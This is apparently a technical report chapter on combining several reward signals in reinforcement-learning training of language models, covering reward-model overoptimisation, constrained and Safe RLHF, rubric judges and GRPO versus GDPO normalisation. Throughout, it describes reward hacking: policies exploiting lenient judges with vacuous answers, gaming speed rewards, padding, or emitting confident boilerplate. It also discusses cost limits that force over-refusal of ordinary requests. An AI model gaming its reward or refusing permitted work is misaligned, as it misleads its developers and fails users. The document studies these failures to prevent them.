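OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because it links the behaviour to the scores of one reward component.

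OpenAI had applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. Abstention had spread in a similar way, from hard questions to easy ones. OpenAI also reused model-written responses as examples for supervised training, so the next model was trained on more text that mentioned goblins.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

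## Composite reward models that fail one component at a time

OpenAI traced the goblins to a single reward component by checking how that component scored them. Other components are harder to catch because they track quality at first and stop tracking it only after the policy has trained on them for a while. When a reward sums several such components, each can fail at a different point in training, so no single stopping time works for all of them.

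### The point where more reward means worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how policies overoptimize a single reward model. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then trained policies with PPO against a proxy and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

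The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it reaches 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and is back to its starting value when $d$ is about 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to about 1.8 and moves it to a $d$ of about 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, so larger proxies did better because their $\beta$ was lower.

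The gold score fell, so the proxies' errors must have been worse than independent noise, as they would be if the policy found kinds of response that the proxies systematically overrated. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, picking responses with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. Only half of any gain in proxy score would be real, but quality would never go down.

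The KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise faster.

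The models in that study are now outdated, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for its curve also fits newer methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model. Correcting for response length didn't remove the curve's decline and may have made it worse.

### Finding the peak for each of two components

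A year after Gao's study, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied what happens when the reward has more than one component. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One component was METEOR, a translation metric that compares a reply's words, synonyms and phrasing with what the human speaker said. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put the reply in the same category as the human's (such as a question or a piece of information) and 0 otherwise.

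Moskovitz and colleagues call the value at which a component stops tracking quality its *proxy point*. To find it, they trained the model on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, with five runs per component. Throughout training, they recorded the scores of both components and a separate evaluation score. For both components, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

The evaluation score was the average of two groups of automatic metrics, one for overlap with the human reply and one for variety of wording. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose metrics that would decline when either component was optimized too far, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests what a developer should do once the score has a peak, but it can't show where METEOR or intent would start to mislead a human reader.

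Measuring each peak separately goes wrong when the components are correlated, because training on one also moves the other. Suppose that quality depends on two components, $a$ and $b$, as

$$q = a + b - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

The last term means that having a lot of both is worse than the separate effects suggest, as it might be if both rewarded copying the human's phrasing. A developer who trains on $a$ alone sees a different peak depending on what happens to $b$:

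| While training raises $a$ | Quality peaks at |
|---|---|
| $b$ stays at 0 | $a = 0.50$ |
| $b$ rises half as fast | $a = 0.43$ |
| $b$ rises equally fast | $a = 0.33$ |

The best combination is 0.33 for each component, which gives a quality of 0.33. If the developer had measured each component while the other stayed at 0 and set both targets to 0.50, quality would be only 0.25.

Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by pooling the measurements from all ten runs. They fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together, then took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. That point differed from the pair of peaks found for each metric separately. Their main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

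The surface is less certain than the separate curves. Every run had trained on one component alone, so the data covered only the paths those runs took, and the fit had to estimate the rest. The fit was a polynomial of degree 10, which is flexible enough to produce a false peak. The best evidence for the joint thresholds is that they later produced a better policy than the separate thresholds did.

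### Multipliers that hold a component at its threshold

A fixed weight keeps pushing a component upward after it has passed its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues instead made the weights adjustable, using *Lagrange multipliers*, a standard tool for optimising one quantity under limits on others. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each component hits its threshold exactly. Training then solves

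$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; v_{\text{KL}} + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_{\text{KL}}$ is higher the closer the policy is to the original, $v_i$ is the average score on component $i$, $\theta_i$ is its threshold and $\mu_i$ is its multiplier. After each batch, the algorithm raises the multiplier of a component that is below its threshold and lowers that of a component that is above it.

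Suppose the METEOR score is 0.20, below its threshold, and the intent score is 0.50, above its threshold. The METEOR multiplier rises and the intent multiplier falls. This version allows multipliers between −1 and 1, so the intent multiplier can become negative, and matching the human's intent then lowers the policy's reward until the intent score comes back down. If the multipliers are 0.8 and −0.3, the remaining weight, $2 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5$, goes to staying close to the original model.

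They compared this with several alternatives, each trained for 128,000 steps:

| Version | What the policy optimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the thresholds | Closeness to the original model, with both components at their thresholds | Best score at the end |
| Reach at least the thresholds | The same, but components may go higher | Nearly as good, though intent kept rising past its threshold |
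| Stay below the thresholds | The weighted sum, with a ceiling on each component | Worse, with unstable multipliers |
| Penalise the distance | The squared distance from each threshold, with fixed weights | Worse |
| Ordinary PPO | The weighted sum, with fixed weights and a KL penalty | Worse |

The comparison was fairly even-handed, because each of the two fixed-weight methods got ten runs to find good settings, the same number used to locate the thresholds. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the version that hit the thresholds was more stable than ordinary PPO, as one would expect if the fixed weights suited only the training length they were tuned for.

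Setting both thresholds 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. When both were 10% higher, the reward for staying close to the original model had little effect on the policy, which raised the component scores past the point where they were useful and ended up worse.

The multipliers can also oscillate. The standard theory guarantees only that the *average* of the policies during training approaches the solution, but the developer releases the last one. Moskovitz and colleagues show a run of the ceiling version in which multipliers and scores oscillated widely. In a later re-implementation with one learned reward model, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the function used to bound the multipliers made them react too slowly, so they stayed high after the policy had met its target, and replaced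 that function with simple clipping. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a different update rule intended to make the final policy converge.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs some access to the true measure of quality. To find the thresholds more efficiently, Moskovitz and colleagues tried searching for them within one run. The algorithm trains the policy to a candidate pair of thresholds, checks the evaluation score there and uses it to choose the next pair. This took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for locating the thresholds first and then training. The search did well, but in one example it settled on a local optimum, and they caution that the range of achievable pairs was small enough for the search to have started near a good one.

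They tested only two components, and the surface method doesn't extend easily to more. A general polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for two components but 184,756 for ten.

### Safe RLHF: maximise one component, limit another

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know where a component stops being useful, only how much of something is acceptable. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked annotators to rank responses on each quality separately and to label each response safe or unsafe. From these judgments they trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, with a positive cost for a harmful response and a negative cost for a harmless one. The objective is

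$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $d$ is a safety margin. With $d = 0$, which Dai and colleagues used in the first of three training rounds, the average response has to be on the harmless side of the line. With $d = 3$, which they used afterwards, the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

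The policy is rewarded for $R - \lambda C$, rescaled by $1/(1+\lambda)$ so that a large multiplier doesn't also make the updates larger. The multiplier changes after each update according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost plus $d$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 1$, a policy that is 2 above the limit raises the multiplier to about 1.08, and a policy 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.92. The step is itself proportional to $\lambda$, so a multiplier that has dropped to 0.1 would rise by less than 1% in response to the same violation. The method may therefore be slow to notice when a policy that was safe for a long time becomes harmful again.

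Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that often complied with harmful requests. After three rounds, the share of responses to their test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer the new model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

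The Safe RLHF paper also reports results for policies trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 and below gave up harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Since these were the only two moderate weights tested, a better-chosen fixed weight might have come closer. A more certain advantage of Safe RLHF is that a developer can set an acceptable average level of harm and let the algorithm find the weight.

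### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues wanted to require every response to be harmless, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A policy can meet such a limit and still give some very harmful answers. For example, nine stock refusals with a cost of −5 each and one very harmful answer with a cost of +15 average −3, which satisfies the stricter limit.

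The same limit can also force a model to refuse. Suppose careful, useful answers cost −2 on average and stock refusals cost −6. A policy can reach an average of −3 only by refusing a quarter of the time, even if none of its useful answers is harmful. A cost model that gives emptier answers a lower cost would recreate the fault in Anthropic's 2022 labels, and the multiplier would push the policy toward those answers.

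Dai and colleagues' test prompts came largely from categories of harm and from red-teaming, so their results say little about refusals of ordinary requests. Two years later, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, wrote that Safe RLHF produces overly cautious models. They trained three newer open models with Safe RLHF and four other methods, including their own, and had GPT-4o rate the results:

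| Starting model | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Helpfulness, other four methods | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.36 | 5.24–5.64 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.94 | 5.42–6.09 | 8.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 | 4.73–4.97 | 8.47 |

Safe RLHF did respectably on both Llama models but very badly on Mistral. The Mistral result looks degenerate because a rival method, which trains a separate model for each goal and averages their parameters, scored higher on both helpfulness (4.90) and harmlessness (8.70), so the loss of helpfulness was unnecessary. But the low helpfulness rating doesn't show how often the model refused, and Liang and colleagues ran Safe RLHF as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

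I expect results like these to vary because the multiplier is so sensitive. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) had already described Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary training.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is above the limit. None of these methods protects a main goal that isn't under a constraint, and Li and colleagues found in 2026 that constrained training could also collapse when they added a brevity reward to mathematics training.

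### Several reward models for one quality

Another approach is to make each component harder to fool. In an *ensemble*, developers train several reward models for the same quality and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues studied this method in 2023. It helps when the models make different mistakes, as in this invented example:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score |
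|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Odd phrasing that fools one model | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Padding that fools all three | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A policy trained against the first model alone would learn the odd phrasing. Training against the ensemble prevents this but doesn't prevent padding, because all three models overrate it. Penalising disagreement between the models wouldn't help, since their scores for the padded answer are as close together as their scores for the good one.

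Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to make the same mistakes. If the annotators tended to prefer longer answers, every model in an ensemble can learn that preference. Li and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, write that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

### Rubrics: many components and one judge

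Since 2025, developers have increasingly used *rubrics* to train models on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical reward, a normalised weighted score:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

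where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is its weight. This is a weighted sum with many components, all scored by the same judge. The policy can raise it by meeting the easiest criteria or by finding the ones on which the judge is most easily fooled.

*Rubric Dropout* measured the second problem by having the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same responses every 20 training steps, on prompts unlike those in training. The paper treats a growing gap between the two scores as the sign of reward hacking. A training judge that was always too lenient by the same amount would produce a constant gap, so a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning what the training judge will accept. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

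*MetaRubric* (2026) looked at individual criteria to find out what the training judge was accepting. It used a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and counted a criterion as satisfied only if all three agreed that it was. The panel's scores declined overall as the training reward rose. The judge sometimes gave a criterion a high score even when the required information was completely missing, which the paper calls *vacuous credit*.

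Suppose a user asks about persistent headaches, and the rubric gives 5 points for listing the warning signs of a serious illness, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care and 2 for mentioning that painkillers can cause headaches. A reply saying that "it is important to know the warning signs and seek care when appropriate" meets none of these criteria, but a lenient judge might award the first two and give it 0.8. A reply that accurately listed only the warning signs would get 0.5. *MetaRubric* subtracts the credit for content that is entirely absent, which would lower the first score to 0 and leave the second at 0.5.

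A better judge only partly prevents reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by a judge that credits criteria the response doesn't meet from failures caused by a rubric that leaves out something important. The researchers trained policies against one judge and evaluated them with a panel of three frontier models from other families. Stronger training judges greatly reduced the first kind of failure but did not eliminate it.

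The second problem remained even with strong judges. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A quality that the rubric leaves out has no component, so this fault differs from a bad component or a badly weighted sum. Rubrics are prone to it because it is easier to list what an answer should mention than everything it should avoid.

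A falling quality score doesn't always indicate reward hacking. In a small experiment with 321 training prompts in *Autorubric* (2026), the score on separate validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and dropped to 0.629 by step 45. The average training score fell from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. Responses didn't simply get longer, and they became less varied as the scores declined. Because the training score also fell, this looks more like an unstable run than a successful exploit, although the paper says other faults in the reward can't be ruled out.

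Researchers have proposed fixes at several stages. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This makes a fixed checklist harder to exploit, but a judge that gives vacuous credit will still give it on the remaining criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases to study how a policy learns to exploit each one and whether the exploitation can be detected from the training responses.

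Developers can also add a separate penalty for a fault the rubric misses. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), responses longer than 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) lose reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. A 6,000-token response loses about 0.23, but a short answer padded to 3,000 tokens loses nothing.

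## Tool calling with two rewards: scale, variance and normalisation

Every criterion in a rubric is scored 0 or 1, so a developer can compare the weights. Other combined rewards add scores on different scales, such as a quality rating out of ten and a yes-or-no safety check, and the weights give little idea of which component the policy will learn from. GRPO adds a second problem by rescaling the total, which can erase differences that the graders recorded. In *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed normalising each reward before adding them. Their clearest test trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for using the right format.

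### Spread decides which reward counts

Suppose a policy gives four answers to one question. A quality grader scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a safety check gives 1 to the first two and 0 to the others. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Answer | Quality | Safety | Sum | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
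| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.24 | +0.48 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.24 | −0.48 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | +1.20 | +0.30 |

GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total, which reinforces C and D, the two unsafe answers. Quality affects the total more than safety does, despite their equal weights, because two of these answers can differ by 6 points in quality but only 1 in safety.

A reward affects the advantages only through how much it varies within the group. If the grader added 100 to every quality score, the advantages would stay the same, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. If the grader multiplied every quality score by ten, safety would hardly count. A bonus of 50 for every safe answer would have no effect on a group where all four answers were safe.

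To normalise each reward first, subtract its average within the group and divide by its standard deviation. Quality becomes −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16, and safety becomes +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Adding the two gives the last column, where B, the better of the two safe answers, has the largest advantage. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as Liu's team does, which makes them a little smaller than the other common convention would.)

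For this group, normalising has the same effect as multiplying the weight on safety by about 4.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations. A developer could set that weight by hand, but it would be wrong for the next group. If the quality scores had been 4, 4, 5 and 5, the two rewards would have had the same spread and the right multiplier would have been 1. The ratio also changes during training as the policy improves on one reward but not the other.

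### When a component stops varying

A saturated component gives every rollout in a group the same score, so its normalised score is zero for all of them. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If all the answers in every group are safe, the safety reward has no effect on training. This is harmless while the answers stay safe, but the other rewards keep changing the policy, and the safety reward can't counteract a drift towards unsafe answers until one is sampled.

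Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such groups arise on problems that are too hard as well as on those that are too easy, and that groups with no right answer are the majority for small models. One existing remedy is to discard groups with identical scores, which wastes the computation spent on them. *COPO* instead compares a prompt's average score with the averages for other prompts in the batch. This gives a group of wrong answers a signal again, but every response in the group gets the same signal, so the policy can't learn which of them came closest.

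When some of the combined rewards are the same for every response in a group, only the rewards that still vary affect training. This happened with format and length on the mathematics problem that all four responses got wrong. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The training rewarded both correct answers and speed, measured as the average number of tokens accepted per pass through the network. When the rollouts in a group were all right or all wrong, only speed separated them, and when they were all wrong, the policy often learned to exploit the speed reward.

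Normalising each reward separately doesn't solve this. In a group where every answer is wrong, correctness normalises to zero but speed normalises to its usual size, so the update favours the faster wrong answers. Hu and colleagues normalised separately and still needed two more measures. They kept a prompt only if at least one rollout was correct and the fastest and slowest rollouts differed by a set minimum. They also added a loss that trains the policy directly on its correct rollouts. Without the filter, the total reward in their runs climbed more slowly and eventually collapsed.

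Normalisation also has a strong effect on components that are almost saturated. If 15 of 16 rollouts are safe, the unsafe one gets a normalised safety score of −3.75 and the others get +0.25 each, which is probably what a developer wants from a safety check. The effect is less desirable for a length score, where it can magnify differences too small for any user to notice. Normalisation turns length scores of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 into −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22, the same values it would give to scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

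### What GRPO's division erases

Liu and colleagues begin with the smallest possible case, two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. A rollout's total is therefore 0, 1 or 2. GRPO computes

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_j$ is the total for rollout $j$. If the two totals differ by $d$, each lies $d/2$ from their average, and the standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{2}$. The $d$ cancels, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whatever the gap.

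| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that when one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the signal should be stronger than when they differ by a single reward. That seems right, though in this small case GRPO loses only the strength of the signal and still reinforces the better rollout.

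With two rollouts, dropping the division restores as many distinctions as normalising each reward does. In larger groups, Liu and colleagues found that dropping the division added only a few to the number of distinct sets of advantages GRPO can produce, while normalising each reward first added many more. This gap widened with more rollouts or more rewards.

One of the paper's examples doesn't work, however. It has three rollouts that each total 1, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper claims that its method gives non-zero ones. But the second reward here is always 1 minus the first, so the normalised scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15 for the second. With equal weights, these add up to zero for every rollout.

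The four responses to a mathematics problem at the start of the report show more clearly what the method does and doesn't recover. Adding the rewards tied the only right answer with a wrong but tidy one. Normalising each reward first puts the right answer slightly ahead, at +0.13 against −0.13, because only one response in four was right while two were tidy, and a rarer success gets a higher normalised score. The wrong, tidy, short answer still gets the largest advantage, +1.87.

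### GDPO: normalise, add, then rescale the batch

The method's full name is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For each prompt, it normalises every reward component within the group and adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them:

$$A_j = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises these sums a second time, across every rollout for every prompt in the batch. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number. If one rollout in a group scored best on both rewards, that group's advantages therefore stay larger relative to other groups'.

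The second step controls the size of the updates. Without it, if the components are unrelated, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so five rewards would produce advantages about 1.6 times as large as two would. Adding a reward would in effect also raise the learning rate. Liu and colleagues found that runs without the second step occasionally failed to converge.

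The weights are now easier to interpret because they apply to scores with the same spread. A weight of 2 on correctness gives it twice the influence of a component with a weight of 1 in any group where both vary.

### The tool-calling experiment

In tool calling, a model writes a structured request, such as a weather lookup for a given city and date, and a program carries it out. Liu and colleagues reused the set-up of an earlier project, ToolRL, with 4,000 training examples that each pair a question with the correct calls. The model had to put its reasoning, its tool calls and its reply to the user in separately marked fields.

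The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. It compared the model's calls with the reference calls on the names of the tools, the names of the parameters and the values of the parameters, then rescaled the share of available points:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} - 3$$

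A call to a weather lookup with two parameters can earn 4 points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. A call with only the date wrong earns 3 points and scores 1.5. The correctness reward can differ by up to 6 between two rollouts, while the format reward can differ by at most 1.

They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and repeated each experiment five times. The test was the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark that covers single calls, several calls at once, conversations over several turns and cases where no tool fits. These are the averages:

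| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for both models, but its gains over GRPO were much smaller than GRPO's gains over the untrained model. Accuracy on multi-turn conversations stayed below 5% for every model. The published benchmark scores are averages without a range, so a gain as small as the 3B model's 0.6 points in format could be due to chance.

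The most striking row is GRPO without the division, which scored 0% on correct format. Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also omit the division, because it gives as much weight to questions on which the rollouts barely differ as to questions on which they differ a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' runs, this version's correctness reward rose as high as GDPO's during training and higher than ordinary GRPO's. Its format reward never improved, and the finished model did worse on format than before training. The run would have looked reasonably healthy to a team that tracked only the correctness reward or only the benchmark's accuracy.

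Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation. Without the division, if four calls in a group are equally correct but one has a broken format, the broken one gets an advantage of −0.75. In a group with two perfect calls and two completely wrong ones, the wrong ones get −3, so the format mistake counts for a quarter as much. With the division, the figures are −1.5 and −0.87, and the format mistake counts for more. The division erases distinctions between totals, but it had also been protecting the smaller reward, at least in groups where the larger one was tied. The policy could presumably ignore the format because the correctness checker still gave credit for calls in badly structured responses.

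They also tried three rewards on programming problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The rewards were the share of tests passed, a length reward given only if all the tests passed, and a reward for code that ran without errors. The share of tests passed under GDPO and GRPO differed by no more than a point on all four benchmarks. But GDPO's responses broke the length limit less often, by 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points, and its code crashed or failed to compile slightly less often. So GDPO mainly improved the secondary rewards here. In mathematics, where a length reward competes with correctness, the policy quickly learned to satisfy the length reward first under both methods.

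### An isolated test of the order of operations

The tool-calling results don't show directly that a difference in spread was to blame. A study from May 2026 comes closer. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a model on mathematics problems without an answer key, using two signals from the model itself:

- **Agreement.** The share of the seven rollouts that reached the same final answer, plus a small bonus for putting the answer in the required box.
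- **Certainty.** How sharply the model's next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options, averaged over the response.

The two signals have different scales, because certainty depends on the size of the vocabulary and agreement can't exceed 1. Joarder and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, with the same prompts, settings and random seeds. One version normalised each signal before adding them, and the other normalised the sum. In both versions the final advantages had a standard deviation of about 1, so the size of the updates can't explain any difference.

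On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the version that normalised first peaked at 73.0% and still scored 67.2% at step 280. The version that added first peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. When the researchers added first, certainty pushed on the probabilities of the model's tokens 10 to 20 times as strongly as agreement did throughout training, even though both had a weight of 0.5. When they normalised first, the two signals had similar strength.

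This is the clearest evidence that the order matters, and it also shows what happens when the wrong signal dominates. A policy trained only on certainty learned to write about a hundred tokens of confident boilerplate. It announced a systematic approach, said that step 1 was to determine the value of something, and stopped without giving an answer. Its GSM8K accuracy rose to 72.9% by training step 40 but was zero from step 200.

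Separate normalisation did not prevent the same end, though:

| Training signal (1.5B model) | Best GSM8K accuracy | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.9% | 0.0% at step 340 |
| Agreement only | 75.0% | 0.0% at step 280 |
| Both, normalised separately | 73.2% | 1.1% at step 340 |
| Both, normalised separately, with an extra penalty | 73.0% | 64.9% at step 340 |
| Reference answers | 74.9% | 73.2% at step 340 |

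With both signals and no further safeguard, accuracy held above 56% until step 240, then dropped to 1.1% within 20 steps. The larger 3-billion-parameter model lasted longer, but by step 340 its score on a harder set of problems had fallen from 64.6% to 47.4%. The extra penalty discourages large changes to the roughly 2% of tokens that contribute most to the model's growing certainty. Adding the penalty to the certainty reward alone only delayed collapse, so the second signal also helped prevent it.

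Balancing the two signals couldn't fix the run because neither one measures whether the answer is right. Seven rollouts that confidently give the same wrong answer score well on both. When all seven agree, the agreement reward is at its maximum, and only certainty still separates them. Joarder and colleagues didn't test whether this made the policy degenerate.

### Correctness as one reward among five

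The strongest objection to normalising each reward comes from Verma (2026), who tried it and gave up. His book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes four failed attempts to train a search agent this way. He also calls his method GDPO, but the name stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and he stresses that the method is his own and not NVIDIA's. The core step is the same, though, as he normalised his agent's five rewards separately within each group. The rewards were correctness, measured by F1 (how closely an answer's words match the reference answer), grounding and three penalties.

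| Run | What he tried | What happened | His diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five rewards, normalised separately | Failed | The correctness signal was diluted |
| G2 | Rewards for the agent's search strategy | Unstable, then crashed | The rewards conflicted |
| G3 | The strategy rewards, gated | Ran out of memory around step 213, no learning | Implementation trouble, and no gain |
| G4 | Rewards based on the marginal usefulness of each action within a budget | No learning by about step 250 | The F1 signal was diluted |

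A hypothetical group of four rollouts shows how dilution can happen. Two rollouts search longer and find the right, well-grounded answer, while the other two give up early and are wrong. The longer searches lose 0.1 each for cost, redundancy and number of actions, small penalties that the developer intended to separate equally good answers. In a plain sum, the right answers total 1.7 and the wrong ones 0. Normalising the components separately gives every component the same spread, so the right answers get +0.87 for F1, +0.87 for grounding and −0.87 for each of the three penalties. These sum to −0.87, so training discourages the right answers.

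The three penalties in this group measure nearly the same thing, so normalisation counts it three times. Verma blames this kind of overlap. He argues that the method makes sense when rewards vary independently, but that in a search task a trajectory that searches well also tends to be better grounded and to cost more, so the separately normalised rewards partly cancel. He adds that the method may still work on a task with unrelated rewards.

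His account is consistent with the difference from NVIDIA's result. Correctness has half the total weight when there are two equally weighted rewards, but only a fifth when there are five. The developer can restore its share by weighting the normalised scores. In the invented group, any weight above 2 on F1 would make the right answers score higher than the wrong ones. But this brings back the hand-tuning that normalisation was supposed to reduce, and the right weight depends on how many of the other rewards overlap.

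The four runs are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Verma has no measured best score for G1 or G2, and G3 stopped because of a memory failure. The run he compares them with used a single combined reward that gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct, and a technique for keeping the policy's output varied, so several things differed at once. His description also mentions only normalisation within each group. If he left out the second normalisation, across the batch, that could account for some of the instability, since omitting it made some of NVIDIA's runs fail.

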